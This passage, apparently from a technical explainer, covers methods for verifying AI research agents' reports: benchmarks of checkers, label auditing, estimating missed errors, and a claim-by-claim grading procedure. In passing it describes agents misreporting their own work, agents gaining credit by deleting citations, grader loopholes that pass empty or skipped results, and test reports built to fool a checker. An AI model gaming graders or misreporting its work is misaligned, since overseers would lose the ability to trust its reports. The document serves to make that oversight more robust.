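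The task also became harder when a judge model had to pick the original from a group with four to seven flawed versions. That matters to developers who generate several reports and keep the highest-scoring one.

#### CRED

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested checkers on economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They needed a reliable checker because their project had generated 1,000 such papers with AI, too many to review by hand. They wrote CRED, a codebook that classifies the errors such a paper can contain, and then measured how many of these errors each checker detected.

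Models quickly got better at finding the error in papers that contained only one. The first "reasoning" models, about 18 months earlier, had detected around 30% of these errors. By February 2026, the best models detected about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. The lowest price for detecting half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested how well these results hold up in less favorable conditions. The detection rate fell when a paper contained more than one error. This is a serious limitation because bad papers often have several errors, as the failed submissions in *Into the Unknown* did. Checkers may stop looking carefully once they have found something to report, but the lower detection rate alone doesn't establish that this is the cause.

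Measuring precision required a human expert to judge whether the reported errors were real. That test used Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best detection rate when the researchers chose it. The 99% result came from a different model, Codex 5.6 Sol, so a developer can't combine the two results to work out how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol would raise.

The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely leave unreviewed.

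#### Why the results differ

Newer models explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks, but probably not most of it. The published REFLECT results don't include Codex 5.6 Sol, which is newer, but they do include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. The best models on CRED already detected about five errors in six at that time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 24% to 33% of pairs on REFLECT's main test.

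The benchmarks ask for different things:

| | REFLECT | CRED |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Research agents' transcripts and reports | Economics papers |
| Task in the main test | Give each version a quality score | Detect the error |
| Success | The original scores higher than the altered version | The checker detects the error |
| Effect of being too critical | No benefit, if both versions lose points equally | Can raise the detection rate |

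A checker that searches for errors can report a single wrong number without assessing how much it matters. A judge model that scores a whole report can reflect that error only by lowering the score, even if everything else is excellent. The two benchmarks' results can therefore both be correct, and an overall quality score is a poor way to find individual errors.

Neither result gives the detection rate for errors agents make naturally. Suppose a developer plants an error by changing the bridge's traffic from 18,000 to 48,000 in one sentence but leaves 18,000 in the summary. A checker can notice the contradiction without opening the source. An agent that misread the source would probably repeat 48,000 throughout the report, and a checker would have to open the source to find the mistake. Seeded errors should therefore spread through a text the way real ones do.

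CRED also measures only the kinds of errors its codebook describes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say the codebook doesn't cover every possible error, and they expect to keep revising it.

### Why human labels need auditing too

Experts make many mistakes when they check claims from long research reports, yet most comparisons of judge models with people treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists with PhD-level knowledge on such claims, including some hidden ones whose answers the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

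According to *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a University of Washington account of the project, the experts had the expertise, but checking one claim could require them to read long texts, combine several documents and stay attentive throughout.

Expert labels this unreliable are a poor standard for scoring a checker. A perfect checker would agree with only 60.8% of them and be marked wrong on the rest. A worse checker that made the same mistakes as the experts would score higher.

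Huang and colleagues therefore treat the labels as open to challenge. Their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. The benchmark stores a label for each claim and the reasoning behind it.
2. A checker evaluates the claims. If it disagrees with a label, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two positions and changes the label if the challenge is more convincing.
4. The benchmark then scores the checker against the revised labels.

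After three more rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at auditing than at labeling claims from scratch in a single pass. This seems right, because an auditor starts with a specific disagreement and the evidence for each side.

However, the agents whose work the experts audited also became more capable each round. An expert who simply deferred to a very accurate agent would improve too, so the rise can't be credited entirely to careful auditing. The auditor is also not strictly independent, because the procedure requires showing them the earlier label and the challenge. But a challenge must come with evidence, unlike the false notes in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, and the hidden claims give some protection against auditors who accept bad arguments.

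The researchers froze the labels after the audits to compare checkers fairly. Their own checker, DeepFactEval, was 83.4% accurate, compared with about 69% for the best earlier system of its kind and 59% for the best traditional fact-checker. Some of the remaining 17% may be errors in the labels rather than in DeepFactEval's verdicts. The audits make this less likely but can't rule it out, because they examine only disagreements, so nobody challenges the label if the benchmark marks a false claim as true and every checker accepts it.

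### When a model rechecks its own claims

A separate check can catch many errors even if the model doing the checking also wrote the claims. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic could tell if research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models were trained. Zyskind kept those papers out of the searches, so the correct answer was that these questions were still open.

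When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it recognized that the question was open in 98% of cases. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly in only 8%. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. The model evidently had the information it needed, so a narrower question could reveal an error in its ordinary answer.

Zyskind tested this on the papers cited in the answers. Each paper got a grade from 0 to 4 for how much of the research question it covered. A 4 meant it answered the question, a 3 meant it differed in one core part, such as the method, and a 2 meant it differed in several. If an answer described a paper as a 3 or 4 but an independent grader, GPT-6 Astra, gave it a 2 or less, the claim counted as wrong. GPT-6 Astra didn't have access to the answer it was checking. The six systems then checked their own claims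 separately.

When all the systems worked from the same lists of papers, their answers contained 38 claims that a paper came close to answering the question. The independent grader rejected 26 of them (68%). The systems' own checks rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct claims. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 38% to 100%, but two larger or similar tests gave comparable results:

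| Test | Wrong claims rejected by the systems' own checks |
|---|---|
| New papers, same reading lists | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| New papers, each system's own search | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Questions altered substantially from published papers | 120 of 138 (87%) |

Only three of the systems worked on the altered questions. Their checks also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions that Zyskind had altered only slightly, so they weren't just rejecting every claim.

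With the shared reading lists, the systems wrote their answers from titles and abstracts, but they usually had the full papers when they checked their claims. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading more of the source, so these results don't mean that a fresh look alone finds most errors. Either way, the practical advice for someone designing a grader is to check each claim separately against the full text.

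The independent grader is also not fully independent, because Astra was one of the six systems. To address this, Zyskind left out Astra's answers in the live-search test. The other five systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims, so the result doesn't depend on Astra agreeing with itself. But no person graded the papers, so a mistake shared by all the models would go unnoticed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

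Two independent checks make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose checker A finds 12 errors in a report and checker B finds 10, including 8 that A also found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors.

The errors that B found can serve as a test of A, much like seeded errors. A found 8 of B's 10, a detection rate of 80%. If A also detects 80% of all the errors in the report, the 12 that it found are 80% of the total:

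estimated total = 12 ÷ (8 ÷ 10) = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

One error therefore probably remains undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

The calculation assumes that each checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. But some errors are easy for both, such as a wrong year on a short page, and others are hard for both, such as a figure in a scanned table. The easy errors increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

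For example, suppose the report contains 20 errors, of which A finds 12 and B finds 10. If the checkers were independent, B would find half of A's 12, so the overlap would be about 6. The estimate would then be 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which is correct. If the checkers tend to find the same easy errors, the overlap might be 8 instead. The estimate would then fall to 15, so only one error would seem to remain undetected when there are six.

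Running the same checker twice is the extreme case of checks that aren't independent. If both runs find the same 12 errors, the estimated total is 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12, so the checker seems to have missed nothing. But this result only shows that the checker is consistent, because both runs could have missed the same errors.

Checkers can miss the same errors when they use the same model, search engine or incomplete page. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using language models to develop and check economic theory, acknowledges this risk in its own procedure. If one model proposes a proof and the model that tries to find errors in it accepts the same flawed step, the check misses the error. The paper rightly treats passing this check as evidence that a proof is correct, though not conclusive evidence.

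Zyskind's counts are an example of how easily the estimate can mislead. The independent grader rejected 26 claims and the systems' own checks rejected 24, including 21 that the grader also rejected. The estimate is therefore 26 × 24 ÷ 21, or about 30 wrong claims. The two checks together rejected 29, so they seem to have missed only about one. But both used language models to read the same papers, and Astra did some of the checking on both sides, so they may have missed the same errors. The calculation also counts as wrong three claims that the independent grader accepted.

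False alarms can inflate the estimate. If two of the four errors that only A reported aren't errors, A has found 10 real errors instead of 12, and the estimate falls from 15 to 12.5. Someone should therefore confirm the reported errors before using the formula. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. If A and B still find 12 and 10 errors but share 7 instead of 8, the estimate rises from 15 to about 17.

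Occasionally the formula estimates many more errors than there are, because a small overlap raises the estimate. If A mostly finds wrong numbers and B mostly finds misquoted court cases, the overlap will be small even if both do their jobs well.

Seeded errors can help correct for a shared blind spot. Suppose that on a large set of seeded errors, A finds 60%, B finds 50%, and 40% are found by both. If A and B were independent, the overlap would be only 30%. Multiplying the estimate of 15 by 40 ÷ 30 corrects for the extra overlap and gives 20, the true total in the example. The correction works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and it can't account for a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

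## How to build a grader that accounts for every claim

A complete grader needs a written record of what it did with every sentence in the output. Without one, nobody can tell a claim that passed from a claim that the grader skipped. This procedure is for a cited research report:

1. Save the report, the text of every page the agent read, and the log of its tool calls.
2. Number every sentence, including those in headings, captions, footnotes and table rows.
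3. Record each sentence either as containing a claim or as exempt, with a reason for every exemption.
4. Split the sentences into single claims without dropping qualifiers, attributions or words such as "after" and "because".
5. Attach the sources to each claim and fetch their full text.
6. Require a supporting quotation for every claim, and use a program to confirm that the source contains it.
7. Have a judge model decide whether the source supports each part of the claim.
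8. Recompute totals, percentages and comparisons from the figures in the sources.
9. Check the report against a list of required content, and check the agent's statements about its own work against the log.
10. Use a program to confirm that every sentence has a record and every claim has a verdict.
11. Return "pass", "fail" or "incomplete".

For the paragraph about the Orrin Bridge, the records might look like this:

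| Record | Claim | Source | Quotation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The bridge opened in 1962. | City's page | "opened to traffic in 1962" | Supported |
| 1b | The bridge carries 48,000 vehicles a day. | City's page | "18,000 vehicles a day" | Unsupported (contradicted) |
| 2a | The bridge's traffic is twice its design load. | City's page, through sentence 1 | "a design load of 24,000" | Unsupported (contradicted) |
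| 3a | Inspectors found corrosion in two piers in 2019. | None | None | Unsupported (no source) |
| 4a | Steel bridges of this age need repainting every five years. | None | None | Unsupported (no source) |

No study has tested the whole procedure, so the case for it rests on evidence about the individual steps.

### Recording every sentence

The first few steps are tedious but take few resources, and they prevent losses that no later step can detect. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a program removed the citation markers from each answer, split the text into sentences and dropped any shorter than 15 characters. A language model then kept only the sentences that made a clinical claim. More than 95% of sentences passed this filter for 11 of the 14 models tested, but only 345 of 792 passed for Claude Haiku 4.5. That model often put its evidence inside the citation marker, so removing the marker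 left too little text to count as a claim. Its published scores therefore cover fewer than half of its sentences. The length limit could also remove real claims, since "Costs doubled." has only 14 characters.

A grader should number the sentences before it removes anything. It should exempt only questions, transitions, descriptions of what the report will cover, and matters of taste. It shouldn't exempt a sentence just because the sentence has no citation or the model classifies it as common knowledge. The grader should also check recaps, since it can compare them with the claims they repeat.

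A simple program can catch some of the errors introduced by splitting a sentence into claims. It checks that every number, date, name and qualifier in the sentence appears in at least one claim. If "up to 18,000 vehicles a day in summer" becomes "18,000 vehicles a day", the program flags "up to" and "in summer" as missing. It can't detect a change of meaning that leaves all the words in place, so the judge model should also receive the original sentence.

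### Saving the sources

A grader that saves each page when the agent reads it can still check claims against that text if the website later changes or blocks automated visitors. The saved copy has to come from the tool log, because an agent can misreport a page in its own notes.

The grader should also try the live link, because readers will open that one. If the saved page supports the claim but the live page no longer does, the record should show both results.

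### What a quotation can prove

A quotation lets a program do part of the check by searching the source for the quoted text. The program in *Verifiable by Construction* accepts exact copies and copies that differ only in formatting, such as capitalization or dash style. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the source in the right order.

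The ellipsis rule is risky. If a page contains the sentence "The bridge is not considered safe", the quotation "The bridge is … considered safe" would pass. A grader should either reject quotations that contain ellipses or give the judge model the whole passage around the quotation.

Most current models can copy text accurately. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 94% of the quotations passed the program's check, and for Claude Opus 5 all of them did. But an accurate quotation may support only part of a claim. Three judge models gave these results for Claude Opus 5's cited claims:

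| Judge model | Fully supported by the quotation | At least partly supported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 37.8% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.6% | 95.5% |

In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised taking daily low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the dose and its purpose but not the starting week.

Claims without full support could still be correct, since the missing evidence was usually in the text that Claude Opus 5 had read. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash searched that text for the missing part of 345 claims, it found a quotation for 316 of them. Counting these quotations raised the share of all claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% figure may be too high, because a program confirmed that the new quotations existed, but no second judge model confirmed that they supported the missing parts.

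The score was also low partly because the instructions were to give a short quotation. When the researchers instead asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim, the share with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% without any further search.

A grader shouldn't reject a claim just because the agent quoted too little of the source. It should search the full source for the missing part and record what it finds.

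### Judging each claim

Some graders check the accuracy of a certain kind of claim only if a judge model first detects such claims in the text. If the model misses them all, the grader skips the accuracy check, and the score doesn't show that it was skipped.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) avoids the problem by having the judge model list the claims, decide each one and combine the verdicts in a single reply. The researchers, who work at the job site Indeed, tested the method on machine-written texts that the judge model had to compare with documents such as résumés and job postings. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether statements about a job seeker were correct, and from 79.2% to 89.2% on whether the skills mentioned were relevant.

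On two other tests, stricter instructions of this kind lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed such labels in 67 samples. But the drops total about 105 verdicts, so some of the new rejections may have been mistakes.

A judge model that writes its own list of claims can still omit one. Giving the model numbered claims and requiring a verdict for each number is safer. If a claim still has several parts, each part needs its own verdict, and the claim counts as supported only if every part is supported.

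The record should also list whether the cited pages support a claim separately from whether the claim is true. In the prompts that Wu and colleagues use, the judge model first decides whether the cited pages support the claim, using only those pages. It can then use other sources to decide whether the claim is true, but it can't change the first verdict. Otherwise, the judge could accept a wrong citation because the claim is true.

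The separation is useful even when a source looks right at first. One report on removing alcohol from wine described equipment called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different process, GoLo. After the judge model received this finding, it lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5.

The same prompts include an instruction not to treat failure to open a source as a contradiction, but an audit found cases in which an inaccessible source had still led to a lower score. When a source doesn't open, a program should mark the claim's support as unresolved instead of leaving that decision to a judge model.

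### Figures, requirements and logs

A program should also do the arithmetic. The judge model only has to identify the figures and the calculation, such as traffic divided by design load.

When the grader checks a calculation, it must take the figures from the sources. The report claims that the Orrin Bridge carries twice its design load. The city's traffic figure gives 18,000 ÷ 24,000 = 0.75, so the claim is false, but a grader that used the report's own traffic figure would get 48,000 ÷ 24,000 = 2 and confirm it. The developer should also set a rounding rule in advance, so that "about 18,000" passes if the page gives 18,140.

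The list of required content should include conditions on the sources. One task in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues allowed only research from before May 2024. A report relied on a housing study and gave its date only as 2024. Verification showed that the journal had published the study on 27 September, so the report had broken the rule even though the study was real.

The grader checks statements about the agent's own work by comparing the log with a list of everything the agent was supposed to read or run.

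### How missing checks turn into passes

The last check before the result needs no judgment. A program confirms that two sums are correct:

all sentences = exempt sentences + sentences with claims

all claims = supported + unsupported + unresolved

Published graders have passed work that they never checked. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the programs that grade 267 tasks in existing benchmarks for agents, and removed 45 tasks with confirmed defects. For 35 of the removed tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another grader, meant to confirm that a web page triggered no alert, passed the page if the browser failed to start. In SWE-bench, an empty test report could earn full credit, so a solution that changed nothing could pass.

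The shortened sample prompt that Qi and colleagues publish has two similar gaps. It passes any text in which the judge model finds no claims, and it has no rule for claims the model couldn't check.

A complete grader should treat an empty claim list, a timeout or an unreadable reply as missing information. The final result then follows from the records:

- The report fails if any claim is unsupported, if required content is missing, or if a statement about the agent's work conflicts with the log.
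- The result is "incomplete" if nothing fails but a claim is unresolved or the sums don't match.
- The report passes only if every claim is supported and all the other checks succeed.

The grader should return the number of supported, unsupported and unresolved claims along with the result.

### The 40-claim report again

The earlier grader gave the invented 40-claim report a score of 92%, but it left 16 claims without a verdict: 6 with unreadable sources and 10 without citations. The new procedure might treat those 16 claims as follows:

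| Claims | Number | What the grader does | Supported | Unsupported | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, with a saved copy of the page | 4 | Checks the saved copy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cited, with no readable copy | 2 | Tries the link again, then refers the claims to a person | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncited, but based on a source cited earlier | 5 | Checks that source | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, and calculated from other figures | 2 | Recomputes the figures | 1 | 1 | 0 |
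| Uncited, with no source in the report | 3 | Marks them as unsupported and searches for evidence | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Adding the 22 supported and 2 unsupported claims from the first check gives totals of 29 supported, 9 unsupported and 2 unresolved. Coverage has risen from 60% to 95%, and the report fails.

The earlier grader found only two of the report's nine errors. The new one flags eight, assuming its verdicts are correct. It also flags one true claim that has no source, which the agent can fix by citing the page the grader's search found. The ninth error is one of the two unresolved claims, so a person has a good chance of finding it.

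The agent can no longer improve its result by deleting a citation, because a claim without a source still counts as unsupported.

After the agent revises the report, the grader should check every new or changed sentence and any claim that depends on it. If the agent fixes all nine problems but nobody can open the last two sources, the result is "incomplete".

### Testing the grader before use

A grader can make mistakes of its own, so a developer should first run it on outputs whose correct result is known. Yin and colleagues test checkers with four kinds of cases: a standard correct solution, other correct solutions, ordinary errors, and solutions designed to fool the checker. For a grader of reports, the developer should add a case with a source that doesn't open. A small set for the Orrin Bridge might be:

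| Test report | Correct result |
|---|---|
| It gives the traffic as 18,000 and links to the city's page. | Pass |
| It gives the traffic as "eighteen thousand" and names the city's page in the sentence. | Pass |
| It gives the traffic as 48,000 throughout. | Fail |
| It gives the traffic as 48,000 and adds that an independent reviewer has verified every figure. | Fail |
| It gives the traffic as 18,000, but the page doesn't load and no saved copy exists. | Incomplete |

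When testing a grader, correct reports are as important as wrong ones. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write programs that check agents' work on 222 tasks, and ran those programs on 4,993 hidden cases. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Even the programs written by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted only 67% of valid solutions.

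Most of the wrong rejections in the analyzed records came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. A developer who tests such a program only on bad work will find no errors.

Incomplete lists caused several of these failures. In one task involving three office items, the program identified the items with a keyword list that didn't include headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup, so it also rejected nine valid solutions. A grader of reports could make the same mistake with a list of accepted citation formats or required terms.

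The models had usually tested their programs, but badly. Yin and colleagues examined 16 programs with unjustified rules. For eight, the model never got a correct solution to pass. For the other eight, it tried only correct solutions that happened to satisfy the faulty rule. A developer should therefore first confirm that one good report passes, then test other good reports that differ in every way the task allows.

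These programs check tool use, databases and code, so the rates may not apply to graders of reports. Yin and colleagues also chose the 16 programs to explain failures they had observed, so the reasons may not be typical. But the recommended tests take little effort, and the mistakes are easy to make in any kind of grader.

It also helps to test the test set. Yin and colleagues require theirs to expose three useless checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the standard solution. They also disable one check at a time and confirm that at least one result changes. If a developer turns off the comparison of numbers and the report with 48,000 vehicles still fails, some other rule must be causing the failure, so the test hasn't shown that the comparison works.

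The number of bad reports in the test set limits what a perfect score can prove. If the true false-pass rate is p, the probability that a grader correctly fails all n bad reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p. With 20 bad reports and no false passes, the rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100, the limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to errors like the ones in the test set.

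### Does full checking cost too much?

Developers often check only some claims to save money, but the judge model's work is fairly cheap. Han and colleagues measured the cost and accuracy of different ways to check claims with GPT-5-mini. The last column applies their prices to a long report with 360 claims:

| Method | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims | Cost for 360 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time | 87.25 | $12.84 | $4.62 |
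| Groups of 10 | 90.91 | $3.65 | $1.31 |
| Groups of 20 | 91.61 | $3.46 | $1.25 |
| Groups of 10, with retrieval | 83.10 | $0.95 | $0.34 |
| Groups of 20, with retrieval | 87.25 | $0.95 | $0.34 |

Checking 20 claims together cost about a quarter as much as checking them one at a time and was slightly more accurate, possibly because neighboring claims help the model interpret each one. The difference in accuracy may also be partly chance, since two very different methods got exactly the same F1, which suggests a small test.

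With retrieval, the judge model receives only the passages that seem relevant in a search. This cut the cost by almost three quarters but lowered F1 by 4 to 8 points, probably because the search sometimes missed the decisive passage. For a report with 360 claims, the saving is less than a dollar, which is rarely worth the loss of accuracy.

At $1.25 each, checking 360 long reports would cost about $450. Han and colleagues' full evaluation, which also scores writing quality, cost $0.50 to $1 per report on average. But their grader doesn't check factual claims that cite no source. Searching the web to check those claims would cost extra, and so would a person's time.

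It is also unclear whether the checking changes anything. Wu and colleagues used about 108 million tokens, the units of text that models process, to verify important claims in 360 reports, or around 300,000 tokens per report. But when their grader chose between pairs of reports, it agreed with a person on 69 of 80 pairs both with and without the verification results.

This is good evidence that selective verification adds little when the aim is to choose the report a reader would prefer. It doesn't show that verification is useless for finding errors, since a single wrong figure may not change which of two reports is better overall.

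### Avoiding the rejection of good reports

The more serious objection to requiring every claim to pass is that it rejects too much good work. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct claims, only 13% of flawless 40-claim reports pass.

Checking the rejected claims a second time can help. Suppose the second check restores four out of five correct claims that the first one rejected. The false-fail rate then drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance that the flawless report passes rises to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. That is a large improvement, but about a third of flawless reports would still fail.

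The second check can also restore claims that are wrong. The grader should therefore restore a claim only if the check produces a quotation that the program can find in the source and that supports the disputed part. The agent can supply the quotation, which gives it a fair way to contest a rejection.

When a report fails, the grader should also return the list of rejected claims. An agent or a person can usually repair one unsupported sentence quickly and keep the other 39.

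### When people should review claims

People should review the unresolved claims first, because the grader has already established that it can't settle them. They should also review claims that could change an important decision, even if the grader accepted them. A rough way to set priorities is

priority = chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of the mistake

Suppose a city will spend $10 million on a new bridge if the traffic figure is right. If the grader has a 5% chance of misjudging that figure and the mistake would waste the whole sum, the expected loss is $500,000. A wrong name for the bridge's architect might cost $100 to correct, so even with a 40% chance of error the expected loss is only $40. The chances are hard to estimate, but the costs often differ enough to determine which claim to check first.

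For the remaining claims, the judge model's explanation can indicate which verdicts are doubtful. Qi and colleagues calculate a confidence score from features of the explanation, such as whether its steps agree with the final verdict and whether its quotations appear in the source. On three tests with GPT-5.4-mini, sending the least certain 18% to 23% of verdicts to people would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Results on new data might be somewhat worse, because these figures use the cutoff that worked best.

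This method can't find a wrong verdict when the judge model's reasoning steps consistently support it. In a test on claims checked against Wikipedia, 59% of the wrong verdicts agreed with at least four fifths of their reasoning steps. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the claims the grader accepted with high confidence, and a sample of the sentences it marked as exempt.
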